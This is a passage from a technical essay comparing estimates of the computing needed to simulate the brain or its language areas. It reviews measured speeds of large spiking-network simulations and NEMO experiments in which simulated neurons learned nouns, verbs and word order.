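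Eliasmith suspects that dendrites matter. His models of attention need more neurons than seems realistic, and they would need far fewer if each dendrite could transform its inputs before passing them on. Leaving out this processing therefore reduces the computing per neuron but increases the number of neurons needed. He estimates that including it would only double the computing, because each cell would then work like a small two-layer network.

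Carlsmith gives an example of why the increase might be small. If a cell adds up 1,000 inputs, at one operation each, and then applies a nonlinear function, such as a threshold, that takes 10, the total is 1,010 operations. If ten dendritic branches each add up 100 inputs and apply their own function, and the cell body then does the same with the ten results, the total is 1,120. Because dendrites form a tree, they can't have more branching points than inputs, so the increase is at most about elevenfold.

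The argument depends on the simulation processing every input at every step. If it processes only the spikes that arrive, a cell with 1,000 inputs, each firing once per second, receives an average of one spike per millisecond. Evaluating 100 branches every millisecond would then take at least 100 times as much computing as the synaptic events. Eliasmith's factor of two is plausible for a few branches, or for branches that the computer can skip while they are inactive.

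Learning requires additional computing. Eliasmith often uses a rule that changes a synapse according to an error signal and the activity of the cells on both sides, which takes three to five operations per synapse. He adds that the total depends on how often the program applies the rule. If the program applies it only when a spike arrives, learning takes about as much computing as the rest of the event. Applying it to every synapse in the brain every millisecond takes around 10<sup>17</sup> to 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s or more for learning alone.

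Pearlmutter's best guess was that learning doubles the computing needed, as it roughly does in artificial networks. Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 operations per event for learning, and notes that many biological changes take seconds or longer, so a simulation might not need to calculate them often. Nobody knows which learning rule the brain uses. Some theorists think a synapse needs several internal variables that change at different speeds, so that new learning doesn't erase old memories. Carlsmith very tentatively estimates that such a synapse takes 2 to 30 times as much computing as a simple one.

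Computing power helps little when researchers don't know what to simulate, as work on the worm *C. elegans* illustrates. The worm has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. But Carlsmith wrote in 2020 that nobody had built a simulated worm that behaves like a real one across a wide range of situations, and that a shortage of FLOP/s didn't seem to be the main reason.

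### A deep network to imitate one neuron

The strongest evidence that much more computing is needed comes from an attempt to replace a single neuron with an artificial network. Beniaguev and colleagues (2020), whose study Carlsmith discusses, started with a detailed computer model of a large cell from the fifth layer of the cortex. They fed it random patterns of spikes and trained artificial networks to predict its voltage and spikes, millisecond by millisecond. A network with seven layers of 128 channels each predicted both very well, explaining about 95% of the variation in voltage. In the published version of the study, the number of layers needed is five to eight.

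Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors. They let current into the cell for a relatively long time, and the amount depends on the voltage already there, so inputs that arrive close together can affect each other. When the researchers removed this effect from the model cell, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough.

Carlsmith worked out what the seven-layer network costs to run. It looks at 35 milliseconds of activity across 1,278 synapses, and each step takes about ten million multiplications with their additions:

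$$\underbrace{1{,}278 \times 35 \times 128}_{\text{first layer}} + \underbrace{6 \times 128 \times 35 \times 128}_{\text{other layers}} \approx 9 \text{ million}$$

That is about 2×10<sup>10</sup> FLOP/s for one neuron at a thousand steps per second, counting each multiplication and addition separately. Multiplying by 10<sup>11</sup> neurons gives 2×10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s for a brain, two million times Carlsmith's central estimate.

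This count is for reproducing biology to a demanding standard, since the network had to match the exact timing of spikes. If the brain relies mostly on average firing rates, much of that precision is unnecessary. Beniaguev and colleagues regard the network's size as an upper bound, because somebody may find a smaller one that works. The network was also built to match another computer model, which may differ from a real cell.

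A more basic problem is that something can be hard to predict without being a powerful computer. Carlsmith gives the example of a hurricane, which takes a supercomputer to predict but can't do what a supercomputer does. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed testing whether a real cortical neuron is a powerful computer by trying to teach it a task that their network can learn, such as recognising handwritten digits. Christiano was very sceptical that a single neuron could do it. If one could, the case that simulating a neuron takes a lot of computing would be much stronger.

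In early tests, the network nevertheless ran about 2,000 times faster than the detailed cell model it imitates. From this, Carlsmith very loosely estimates that simulating a whole brain with the cell model might take 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP/s. The mouse cortex simulation also uses this computationally demanding kind of model, which divides each neuron into many compartments.

### An estimate dominated by the cerebellum

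Carlsmith's survey also includes an informal 2015 estimate of about 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s for the whole brain. The estimate treats each neuron as a small convolutional network, a type of artificial network common in image recognition, because dendrites can produce their own spikes and combine signals before the signals reach the cell body. It is meant as a lower bound, since it leaves out learning, gene regulation and most of the chemistry inside cells.

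This estimate also counts biological processes, but it is high because it translates them into deep learning operations. Brain simulators normally calculate how charge spreads through a cell with an approximation that takes little computing. This estimate instead uses convolution, which takes far more, on the grounds that a network built from convolutions can learn. Dendrites may be as important as the estimate's author believes without requiring a method that takes so much computing.

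Nearly all of the total comes from the cerebellum, especially its Purkinje cells, which have enormous dendritic trees. The calculation uses 100 million of these cells, almost seven times the 15 million in the anatomical figures given earlier. The corrected total would still be very large, but most of the computing would be for cells outside the cortical language areas. The estimate is therefore much more informative for a whole-brain simulation than for a small one built for language.

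Its author rejects the idea that better software could make up the difference. He argues that evolution ruthlessly optimises an organ that uses so much energy, so engineers who don't understand the brain are unlikely to do its work with less computing. But evolution was optimising for energy use in living cells, and a method that is efficient there may be inefficient on a chip.

### Byrnes and the gaming computer

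Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, reached almost the opposite conclusion in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). He put a 75% probability on one high-end gaming computer being enough to run a human-level AI at human speed, by which he meant an AI that could do original science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. His example was a computer with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card, which performs about 8×10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s. He considered 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s a very conservative upper bound on what such an AI would need.

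He starts from Carlsmith's mechanistic method and makes three changes. He prefers 10<sup>14</sup> synapses to 10<sup>15</sup>, because the higher figure comes from treating every neuron in the brain like a large cortical cell. The counts in the previous section, between 17 and 162 trillion, support the lower figure. He then allows one operation per event. Finally, he thinks engineers who understood the brain's learning method could write it directly for a chip and cut the computing needed by perhaps another factor of 100, though he gives no calculation for that number.

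Byrnes counts only the computing needed to match the brain's function. He compares simulating neurons to multiplying two numbers by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator, which is possible but very slow. In a December 2025 update, he adds the example of the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console that ran at about 3 megahertz. One programmer struggled to emulate it faithfully in real time on a 3-gigahertz PC, a thousand times faster, though less faithful emulators had run the same games on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s.

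The example shows how much computing exact imitation can take, but programmers already knew how the console worked and which details players would notice. Nobody has this knowledge of the brain. Byrnes's main doubt about his estimate is that researchers may miss an important principle of intelligence and need much more computing to make up for it. His estimate is also only for running a finished AI. He believes that training one from scratch would take only about as much computing as running it for 20 years, because people learn that way, but this too depends on finding the brain's method.

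A commenter on Byrnes's article accepted about 10<sup>14</sup> synaptic events per second but disputed that a graphics card could handle them. Such cards reach their top speed only when multiplying large, dense tables of numbers, and a table of the connections between neurons would be mostly empty. Filling the gaps with zeros would raise the requirement to about 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s. The card would also have to fetch about 10<sup>14</sup> bytes of synaptic strengths per second, but it can fetch only 10<sup>12</sup>, so by this argument one brain needs about a hundred cards.

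Byrnes replied that a brain has far fewer bytes of knowledge than synapses. He first put the limit at 10 gigabytes, then raised it to 100 in June 2024 after considering people with extraordinary memories, such as Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. A 4090 holds 24 gigabytes and could read 100 gigabytes only ten times per second, so the higher limit makes a single card seem less likely to be enough, though Byrnes kept his 75% estimate. The commenter's objection rules out a neuron-by-neuron simulation on one card, but is weaker against a program that stores the same knowledge in another form, if anyone can write one.

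### What a billion neurons would need

The smallest anatomical target, the classical language areas on both sides, has about 1 billion neurons and 1 to 10 trillion synapses. With Furber's assumptions, the formula gives

$$10^{9} \times 10^{4} \times 10 \times 10 = 10^{15}$$

instructions per second. Carlsmith's lowest and highest assumptions give 10<sup>11</sup> and 10<sup>15</sup>. For Eliasmith, a reasonable figure is about ten operations per event: at least three to multiply, filter and add, twice that with dendrites, and three to five more for learning. At one spike per second, that comes to 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>14</sup>.

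| Estimate | What it counts | Whole brain, per second | 1 billion neurons, per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | Function only | at most 10<sup>14</sup> | at most 10<sup>12</sup>–10<sup>13</sup>, in proportion to synapses |
| Carlsmith, mechanistic method | Function, using simplified biology as a guide | 10<sup>13</sup>–10<sup>17</sup> | 10<sup>11</sup>–10<sup>15</sup> |
| Eliasmith's rules, with learning at each event | Simplified biology, judged mainly by function | 10<sup>15</sup>–10<sup>16</sup> | 10<sup>13</sup>–10<sup>14</sup> |
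| Furber | Simplified biology | 10<sup>17</sup> | 10<sup>15</sup> |
| Informal estimate of 2015 | Biology, including dendrites | 10<sup>21</sup> | about 10<sup>19</sup> in proportion to neurons, probably too high for cortex |
| One seven-layer network per neuron | Biology of each cell's response, without learning | 2×10<sup>21</sup> | 2×10<sup>19</sup> |

Estimates for the same number of neurons span eight orders of magnitude, whereas going from 1 billion neurons to a whole brain raises the estimate by about two orders of magnitude. Leaving out the two highest estimates, which depend on complicated dendrites, reduces the spread to four orders of magnitude. Even with simple neuron models, a learning rule that updates every synapse each millisecond would take 3×10<sup>15</sup> to 5×10<sup>16</sup> operations per second, more than Furber's total.

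A single gaming card has enough raw speed for the lower half of Carlsmith's range, and about a dozen would match Furber's total. At the other extreme, simulating each neuron with its own seven-layer network would take about 50 supercomputers like Fugaku, the Japanese machine that ran the mouse cortex simulation, even if each ran at its peak of 4×10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s.

Memory raises the number of cards needed at the low end. At one byte per synapse, 1 to 10 trillion synapses take 1 to 10 terabytes, which would fill roughly 40 to 400 cards. Carlsmith mentions a brain simulation by Eugene Izhikevich, who devised the neuron model described above, that would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store its synapses. Izhikevich didn't have that much memory, so his program regenerated the connections at every time step. A simulation that works this way can't learn a language, because it doesn't store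 the changes that learning makes to its synapses.

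## Measured simulations: how large and how fast

*Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) reviews how fast different machines simulate the same small network, a patch of cortex with about 77,000 neurons. One of the machines is the RTX 4090, the gaming card on which Byrnes based his estimate. A single card took 0.27 seconds to simulate each second of activity, processing roughly 3.5 billion synaptic events per second of computing time. At its peak of 8×10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s, the card could have done some 23,000 operations in the time it spent on each event, whereas Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 operations per event. Operation counts are therefore a poor guide to how fast a simulation will run, and measured speeds are a better one.

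### One square millimetre of cortex

The small network is the cortical microcircuit, a model that Potjans and Diesmann published in 2014. It represents the tissue under one square millimetre of cortical surface, with 77,169 neurons in four layers and about 300 million synapses. Each neuron is modelled as a single point, and the synapses don't change through learning. At first, computers needed several minutes to simulate each second of activity. Builders of simulators adopted the model as their standard test, partly because it has a realistic number of synapses per neuron, which avoids uncertainty about how shrinking the network would affect its behaviour.

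In 2018 the neuromorphic machine SpiNNaker ran the model 20 times slower than real time. Rhodes, Peres and colleagues reached real time in 2019 with the same chips, using 12 boards instead of 6 (*Real-Time Cortical Simulation on Neuromorphic Hardware*). Most of the speedup came from having separate groups of cores update the neurons and process incoming spikes. Previously, each core had done both jobs for its own neurons. The team then ran the model continuously for 12 hours.

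Rhodes and colleagues distinguish keeping up with real time at every step from keeping up only on average. The model takes steps of 0.1 milliseconds and produces about 25 spikes per step on average, but at its peaks up to 55 from excitatory neurons and 38 from inhibitory ones. A machine that can handle only the average load will fall behind or lose spikes at every peak, even if the whole run finishes on schedule. Falling behind by a few milliseconds would hardly matter in a conversation, where pauses last 200 milliseconds. Lost spikes might matter more, because the network would learn from incomplete activity.

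Other machines have since run the model much faster. In 2023, a cluster of 35 boards with FPGAs (chips with reconfigurable circuits) ran it 20 times faster than real time. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) reports the current record of 22.7 times, set with four Graphcore IPUs, commercial AI processors in which every core has its own memory. At that speed, simulating three years of experience would take about seven weeks, but the network has only 77,000 neurons.

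### Larger networks

Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, simulated 32 vision-related areas of the macaque cortex, each as a patch of one square millimetre. The network has 4.13 million neurons and 24.2 billion synapses. It ran about 15 times slower than real time on 32 graphics processors (GPUs), one for each area.

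The mouse cortex simulation has about as many synapses as the macaque model. According to SciTechDaily, it has nearly ten million neurons in 86 connected regions. Its slowdown of 32 is only about twice that of the macaque model, but it ran on 145,728 nodes (separate computers) of the Fugaku supercomputer, while the macaque model used 32. Most of the difference in node count must come from the mouse model's branching neurons. Bossard, Bekri and Destexhe (2026) report in *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* that a detailed model of part of the rat cortex needs about six days on 120 processors to simulate ten minutes of activity, a slowdown of 864. They also mention a model of one human hemisphere with millions of simpler neurons, whose running time implies a slowdown of about 94.

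Two groups have simulated as many neurons as a human brain contains. In *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*, Lu and colleagues (2022) simulated 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 GPUs. Each second of brain activity took 65 seconds to simulate when the neurons fired seven times per second on average. At that speed, simulating a child's first three years would take 195 years. In September 2026, Feng, Lyu and colleagues announced in *CerebroSim* that they had simulated the same number of neurons with 100 trillion synapses, using 18,432 nodes of the Chinese supercomputer LineShine. Their abstract gives the arithmetic speed but not how long the simulation took per second of brain activity.

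Golosio and colleagues estimate that JUPITER, a German supercomputer, could hold a network of 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. This is a projection, though a news report by Tangermann, *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer*, can give the impression that the network has already run. The largest network Golosio's team ran had 230 million neurons and 2.59 trillion synapses, on 1,024 GPUs of the Italian supercomputer Leonardo. For larger networks on Leonardo, they had four processes each build the share it would hold in a full run, without building the rest or simulating any neurons firing. This shows how much memory a network needs and how long it takes to build, but not how fast it would run.

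| Network | Neurons | Synapses | Neuron detail | Plasticity | Machine | Slowdown factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microcircuit, Rhodes and colleagues | 77,169 | 0.3 billion | Point | Off | 12 SpiNNaker boards | 1 |
| Microcircuit, Schöfmann and colleagues | about 77,000 | 0.3 billion | Point | Off | 4 Graphcore IPUs | 0.044 |
| Macaque visual areas, Golosio and colleagues | 4.13 million | 24.2 billion | Point | Off | 32 GPUs | 15 |
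| Mouse cortex, SciTechDaily | nearly 10 million | 26 billion | Many compartments | Apparently none | Fugaku, 145,728 nodes | 32 |
| Random network, Golosio and colleagues | 230 million | 2.59 trillion | Point | – | Leonardo, 1,024 GPUs | – |
| Human brain scale, Lu and colleagues | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | Point | Individual synapses not stored | 14,012 GPUs | 65 |
| Human brain scale, Feng and colleagues | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Spiking | Synapses regenerated, not stored | LineShine, 18,432 nodes | – |
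| Projection for JUPITER, Golosio and colleagues | 20 billion | 100 trillion | Point | – | JUPITER | Not run |

A dash marks a missing figure.

### What neuromorphic machines can hold

Makers of neuromorphic machines usually announce how many neurons a machine can hold, which can be far more than anyone has run on it at natural density. Intel said in 2024 that its Hala Point system could hold 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. In 2025, Zhejiang University said its Darwin Monkey could hold more than 2 billion neurons and 100 billion synapses. Both match the smallest language target in neurons, but with only about 111 and 50 synapses per neuron, respectively. At 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron, Hala Point could hold 13 to 128 million neurons, and Darwin Monkey 10 to 100 million.

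The microcircuit is a useful check because it takes up much more of a machine than you would expect from its neuron count. The real-time run on SpiNNaker used 12 boards with 576 chips, or about 134 neurons per chip. Furber's 2004 sketch had a million neurons per node. Part of the shortfall is due to the benchmark's time steps of 0.1 milliseconds, because SpiNNaker's designers had planned for steps of one millisecond.

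BrainScaleS, a machine from Heidelberg, has a separate analogue circuit for each neuron and runs 10,000 times faster than real time, but only a reduced version of the microcircuit fits on it. Its successor, BrainScaleS-2, has 131,072 synapses per chip, and Schöfmann and colleagues calculate that the full microcircuit would need more than 2,000 chips. Intel's Loihi chips restrict the delays, the behaviour of the neurons and the precision of synaptic strengths. These restrictions may be harmless in a network that learns language, but nobody knows in advance which ones are.

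Rhodes and colleagues argue that SpiNNaker should keep running in real time as networks grow, because each chip has a router that copies small messages to many destinations. This is plausible if each neuron keeps the same number of inputs, since the work per core stays about the same. But their evidence comes from a network of only one size, and messages have further to travel in a larger machine.

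### Why peak arithmetic does not give real time

The 18,432 LineShine nodes that Feng and colleagues used have a combined peak of about 2.2×10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s. Their simulation sustained 2.4×10<sup>16</sup>, about 1% of that. They also estimate 7.3×10<sup>15</sup> for the mouse simulation, about 2% of what Fugaku can do. Both teams worked hard on efficiency, so careless programming doesn't explain these low percentages.

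Much of the loss comes from memory. When a neuron in the microcircuit fires, the program has to find an average of 3,880 receiving neurons and add a small number to the input of each. The additions are quick, but the receiving neurons' records are scattered across memory, and the processor has to wait for each one. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), which describes a platform for simulations of the size that Lu and colleagues ran, also attributes the loss to memory size and the speed of memory and communication rather than to computation.

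Schöfmann and colleagues got their speed by keeping every synapse in the fast memory beside a processor core. In their runs, updating the neurons took less time than any other part of the work. But this memory is small, and the microcircuit needed at least four processors, each holding about 75 million synapses. A network of 1 billion neurons, with 1 to 10 trillion synapses, would need between 13,000 and 130,000 processors. Energy looks like less of a problem. The team measured 13 nanojoules per synaptic event for the processors alone. At that rate, the larger network would use 13 to 130 kilowatts if its neurons fired once per second.

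Processors also have to send each other spikes. In Feng and colleagues' brain-scale simulation, each process sends messages to an average of about 19,000 others, and the average message is 357 bytes long. Network links approach full speed with packets of 4,000 to 8,000 bytes, so messages this short would use about 4% of the available bandwidth. The team therefore bundles messages going the same way and relays them through intermediate processes. Because spikes take time to travel through a real brain, a simulated spike isn't due at its destination until about 76 time steps after it was fired, on average, so the program can send it whenever the network is quiet.

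Adding processors doesn't reliably speed up a simulation, because each processor then has less to compute and must exchange messages with more of the others. Schöfmann and colleagues' simulation ran at 22.7 times real time on four processors, but at no more than 15.6 times on eight. Larger networks give each processor more to compute. Feng and colleagues report 94% efficiency when they spread a network of fixed size over more nodes, which suggests that communication was not yet limiting the speed. But they were already using four fifths of LineShine, so the remaining nodes could have made the simulation at most 1.2 times faster.

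Even the time it takes to start a calculation matters at high speeds. Running the microcircuit 100 times faster than real time, which many modellers would like, leaves one microsecond for each step. Sending a message takes about half a microsecond on a modern network and five microseconds on an older one. Senk and colleagues point out that one popular GPU program starts four separate calculations per step, each with a delay of at least 2.5 microseconds, which alone limits it to about ten times real time. Running in real time allows 100 microseconds per step, or 1,000 if the simulation can use one-millisecond steps.

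Kurth and colleagues are more hopeful, arguing that larger networks are easier to simulate relative to their size. A neuron has at most about 10,000 inputs however large the brain is, so larger networks are more sparsely connected. If they are right, the microcircuit is close to a worst case. The macaque model is a partial test of this. One GPU had run the microcircuit at a slowdown of 1.8. Each GPU in the macaque simulation was of the same type and held about two and a half times as many synapses, so from size alone we might expect a slowdown of about 5, but it was 15. The two results come from different programs, and the macaque network's activity is burstier, so communication may not account for all of the extra time. Still, sparser connections didn't make up for the need to send spikes between 32 machines.

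Arithmetic makes up a larger share of the work when the neurons are more detailed. Wang and Aimone suspect that learning and realistic dendrites will eventually make neurons require more computation than synapses.

### What plasticity adds

*Scaling of a large-scale simulation of synchronous slow-wave and asynchronous awake-like activity* (Pastorelli, Capone and colleagues, 2019) reports how much memory each synapse takes in its simulation program. A fixed synapse takes 12 bytes, which identify the two neurons and record the strength, delay and type of the connection. A plastic synapse, which can learn, takes 20 bytes because the program must also store when the synapse was last active and how much change it has accumulated.

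Plasticity also requires more computation. The program visits a fixed synapse only when a spike arrives, but it must visit a plastic one again whenever the receiving neuron fires. If neurons on both sides fire at similar rates, that doubles the number of visits, in line with Pearlmutter's guess that learning doubles the computing. The program adds up the small changes in a synapse's strength and applies them once per simulated second. Pastorelli and colleagues ran networks of up to 46 million neurons and over 70 billion synapses, but with plasticity switched off.

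At 20 bytes each, the 1 to 10 trillion synapses of the smallest target would take 20 to 200 terabytes, and 100 trillion synapses would take 2,000 terabytes. The LineShine nodes that Feng and colleagues used have more than 10,000 terabytes of memory in total, so a human-scale network with plastic synapses could in principle fit, but only about 1,200 terabytes of that is fast memory. Feng and colleagues save memory by recalculating connections when needed, as Izhikevich did. According to Golosio and colleagues, Lu and colleagues' program doesn't store individual synapses either, so in that form neither simulation could keep anything it learned.

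The standard benchmark does little to discourage such savings. Senk and colleagues report that the microcircuit's measured activity stays the same if every synapse in a group has the group's average strength, so a program can pass the test without storing individual strengths. They ask researchers to use programs that could in principle support learning, and to disclose when they don't. They expect even the microcircuit to run slower than the published records when it is learning, and write that researchers still can't study plasticity in larger models. Every confirmed real-time speed in the table is for a network that wasn't learning.

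### The gap in neurons

The usual calculation takes the microcircuit as the largest network that runs in real time and divides each anatomical target by its number of neurons. For the smallest target, this gives

$$\log_{10}\frac{10^{9}}{77{,}169} \approx 4.1$$

orders of magnitude. For the 16 billion neurons of the cortex it gives 5.3, and for the 86 billion of the whole brain 6.0.

In 2019, Yamazaki and colleagues reported a real-time simulation of a larger network than the microcircuit, a cat-sized cerebellum with about a billion neurons. By neuron count, it reaches the smallest target and is 1.2 orders of magnitude short of the cortex and 1.9 short of the whole brain. But most neurons in a cerebellum are granule cells, and a billion of those have only about 5 billion synapses, 200 to 2,000 times fewer than the language areas.

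The microcircuit is therefore a better starting point for cortex, but an estimate based on it should also account for its speed, which was 22.7 times faster than real time. If that speed could be exchanged for size without loss, the same method would run 1.75 million neurons in real time. The macaque result suggests that this estimate is optimistic.

| Starting point | To 1 billion neurons | To 16 billion | To 86 billion |
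|---|---|---|---|
| Microcircuit in real time, by neurons | 4.1 | 5.3 | 6.0 |
| Microcircuit in real time, by synapses | 3.5–4.5 | 4.7–5.7 | 4.8–5.7 |
| Microcircuit with its extra speed exchanged for size, by neurons | 2.8 | 4.0 | 4.7 |
| Cat-sized cerebellum in real time, by neurons | 0 | 1.2 | 1.9 |

*The gap in orders of magnitude.*

These figures each compare a target with a network that ran on a particular machine, and most of the machines were small. The record microcircuit simulation ran on four processors. A laboratory with 14,000 GPUs, as many as Lu and colleagues used, could divide a billion neurons into about 71,000 per GPU, slightly less than one microcircuit. A single gaming card runs a microcircuit nearly four times faster than real time. Lu and colleagues' simulation processed about 5 trillion synaptic events per second of computing. A billion-neuron network in which each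 neuron fires once per second would need 1 to 10 trillion to run in real time.

For the smallest target, with simple neurons and no learning, existing supercomputers probably have enough processors, but nobody has shown that thousands of them can exchange spikes quickly enough to stay in real time. If the macaque model is a guide, the remaining gap is one or two orders of magnitude in speed, rather than four orders of magnitude in size. Lu and colleagues' network has as many neurons as a human brain and runs 65 times slower than real time, though it has fewer synapses than most estimates for a brain and does not learn.

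### Nowotny's objection and Diesmann's case for size

Tangermann reports that Thomas Nowotny, who works on brain simulation at the University of Sussex and co-wrote the review of microcircuit speeds, told *New Scientist* that "even if we can make simulations of the size of a brain ..."

The human-scale runs illustrate his point. Feng and colleagues derived their network's wiring from magnetic resonance imaging, which shows how strongly regions are connected but not which neuron connects to which, so their program has to fill in the individual connections. Golosio and colleagues' largest network doesn't represent any particular brain region, and any neuron in it can connect to any other at random. An overview that the Allen Institute published in May 2026 distinguishes simulating a brain's behaviour from emulating the brain, which means reproducing the structure that causes the behaviour.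 Scientists have mapped the wiring of an entire fruit fly brain, with about 140,000 neurons. According to the overview, working emulations of flies and young zebrafish should arrive in three to eight years, while a human emulation is a few decades away and will probably need something like a whole data centre.

Markus Diesmann, one of the microcircuit's creators, leads the work planned for JUPITER. He argues that size is worth pursuing for its own sake: "We know now that large networks can do qualitatively different things than small ones."

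Shrinking a network probably changes how it behaves. In the microcircuit, each neuron receives input from about 5% of the others. In a version with a tenth of the neurons and the same number of inputs per cell, each neuron would receive input from about half the network. Neighbouring cells would then share much of their input and tend to fire together. Reducing the number of inputs instead would give each spike a larger effect on the neuron receiving it. Neither version would behave quite like cortex. Some behaviour also requires several areas. The macaque model can settle into different patterns of activity depending on the strength of the connections between its areas, and a model of a single area has no such connections.

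But these are differences in activity, and Diesmann's claim is about what networks can do. Nobody has yet shown that any of the large networks in the table can do something useful that a small one can't. Lu and colleagues came closest by fitting their model to brain scans of people performing a visual task, but the model did not perform the task itself. For some purposes, size may not matter much. Senk and colleagues note that a set of equations for the average activity of each group of neurons reproduces the main statistics of the microcircuit without simulating individual cells. Diesmann's argument is a good reason not to conclude that a large network would fail because a small one did, but it doesn't establish how large a network must be for language to appear.

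Nowotny's objection is strongest against plans to copy an adult brain that already speaks, because nobody has a complete map of its wiring. A simulation that learns as a child does would acquire many of its connections from experience, so its builders would not need such a map. They would still need a suitable starting structure and learning rule, which a larger computer does not provide. The comparison between a gorilla and a child with one hemisphere suggests that these matter a great deal.

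## Experiments in which simulated neurons learned some language

Several research groups have taught words or simple sentences to networks of simulated neurons. The largest have a few million neurons, hundreds of times fewer than the billion or so in the classical language areas. These experiments test fairly directly how much language a small network can learn, as long as we account for what its builders put in beforehand.

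*Simulated Language Acquisition in a Biologically Realistic Model of the Brain* (Mitropolsky and Papadimitriou, 2025) probably comes closest to how a child learns. Its network receives grounded sentences, which are paired with signals for what they describe, such as the sight of a dog running. From these it learns what some nouns and verbs mean, which words are nouns and which are verbs, and what order to put them in.

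### The NEMO model

The experiment uses NEMO, a simplified model of the brain made up of separate areas, typically with a million neurons each. Each neuron has a 1% chance of connecting to any other neuron in its area, so it gets about 10,000 inputs from within that area. Researchers choose which areas to link, and the program also connects neurons between linked areas at random. Every synapse starts with a strength of 1.

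Time passes in steps that stand for about 20 milliseconds each. At every step, the program adds up each neuron's input from the neurons that fired at the step before:

$$I_i(t+1) = \sum_{j \text{ fired at } t} w_{ji}$$

Here $w_{ji}$ is the strength of the synapse from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$. Only the $k$ neurons with the largest totals in each area fire, where $k$ is typically about 1,000. This rule replaces the inhibitory cells that limit activity in a real brain. If neuron $j$ fires and neuron $i$ fires at the next step, the synapse from $j$ to $i$ becomes 5% stronger, so 14 pairings roughly double its strength.

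NEMO's neurons are simpler than the point neurons of the microcircuit. They keep no voltage from one step to the next, they all fire in time with each other, and one second takes 50 steps instead of the microcircuit's 10,000. In an active area they fire about 0.05 times per second on average, below even Lennie's energy-based estimate of 0.16 for the cortex. In *The Architecture of a Biologically Plausible Language Organ*, Mitropolsky and Papadimitriou (2023) concede that the synchrony is unrealistic, but cite simulations in which unsynchronised neurons showed the same basic behaviour.

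A word or an object in NEMO is an assembly, a set of strongly interconnected neurons that fire together. Mitropolsky (2023), in *The Simplest Neural Model and a Hypothesis for Language*, explains how one forms. When the same thousand neurons in one area keep firing into a second area, the cells that fire first in the second area are those that happen to have the most connections from the thousand. These cells then excite their own neighbours, so a somewhat different set fires in the next round. But each round strengthens the synapses between cells that have just fired in succession, and soon the same cells fire every time. Without this plasticity, the set never settles. Once it has settled, the cells form an assembly that can keep itself firing, and activating about 40% of it brings back the rest within a few steps.

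### Nouns and verbs from two-word sentences

The network for learning words has an area for the sounds of words, a visual area, a motor area and two areas where word assemblies can form. One of these two is meant for nouns and has especially strong links to the visual area, while the other is meant for verbs and has strong links to the motor area. Up to ten more areas represent things like smell, emotion and place.

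For the sentence "dog jumps", the researchers activate the visual assembly for a dog and the motor assembly for jumping, and keep both active throughout the sentence while the sound assemblies for "dog" and "jumps" fire one after the other, for two steps each. From this sentence alone, nobody could tell which word names the animal. English puts the subject first and Irish puts the verb first, and the same network must be able to learn either order.

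The network solves this by receiving the same word in different sentences. Each time "dog" appears, the noun area receives the sound of "dog" and the sight of a dog, so the same cells fire and form an assembly. The verb area receives the sound of "dog" together with the dog's action, which may be jumping in one sentence and eating in the next, so the set of cells that fires keeps changing and no assembly forms. After training in which "dog" appeared with seven verbs, the word activated the same cells in the noun area every time, while only about 30% of the cells it activated in the verb area stayed the same.

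Mitropolsky and Papadimitriou count the experiment as a success when every word passes three tests:

1. The word's sound or its meaning activates a stable assembly in the correct word area.
2. The sound leads to the meaning through that assembly, and the meaning leads back to the sound.
3. The word has no stable assembly in the other word area, so the network can tell nouns from verbs.

Their 2023 version used explicit thresholds for similar tests. For example, activating a word's meaning had to reactivate at least 75% of the cells that represent its sound.

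The number of sentences the network needed grew in proportion to its vocabulary, at about ten per word. Mitropolsky said in December 2023 that the system could handle about 20 words. Learning that many takes 200 sentences, or 400 words of speech, in which each word appears about 20 times. Adults addressed roughly 400 words an hour to the Dutch child in Dupoux's table. The training takes only 16 seconds of simulated time because each word lasts 40 milliseconds, a tenth of the length Dupoux assumed.

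A child would be unlikely to learn 20 words in an hour, but the network has an easier task. Every word refers to something in the scene presented with it, and the scene contains little else. This almost eliminates Quine's problem of what "gavagai" refers to, since the only candidates are one object, one action and perhaps a few associated signals. However, the network still learned when up to about half of the training sentences had a transitive verb and a second noun, as in "the boy pushes the train". In the 2023 version, presenting single words between sentences cut the training time by more than 40% when the vocabulary was small.

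NEMO is usually described as having a million neurons per area, but the experiment that produced the figure of ten sentences per word used 100,000 per area, with only 50 firing at a time in each word area. With five to fifteen areas, the network had 0.5 to 1.5 million neurons in total.

### Word order and new sentences

The network needs more areas to learn word order. Three represent the roles in a scene: who acts, the action, and who or what it affects. Three more represent the subject, verb and object of a sentence, and another represents the sentence's mood, such as statement or question. Only one of the three role areas can be active at a time, because the one with the most input silences the other two.

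Suppose the network receives a scene of a girl pushing her father, along with the spoken sentence "Sister pushes Dad". The sound of "sister" activates the noun, then the role of the one acting, then the subject area. The subject area is still firing when "pushes" activates the role area for the action. Plasticity strengthens the synapses between these two areas, and the network thereby learns that the verb follows the subject.

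To make the network produce a sentence, the researchers present it with a scene and a mood. The mood assembly activates the role area it connects to most strongly, which in English is the actor's. The network then outputs the noun for the actor, and a trigger signal silences all three role areas for one step. When they become active again, input from the subject area favours the action, so the verb comes next. The object follows in the same way.

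After every ten training sentences, Mitropolsky and Papadimitriou tested the network on scenes whose descriptions it had never heard. It eventually put the words in the correct order in sentences with and without an object. The number of training sentences it needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the vocabulary and to the number of moods with their own word order.

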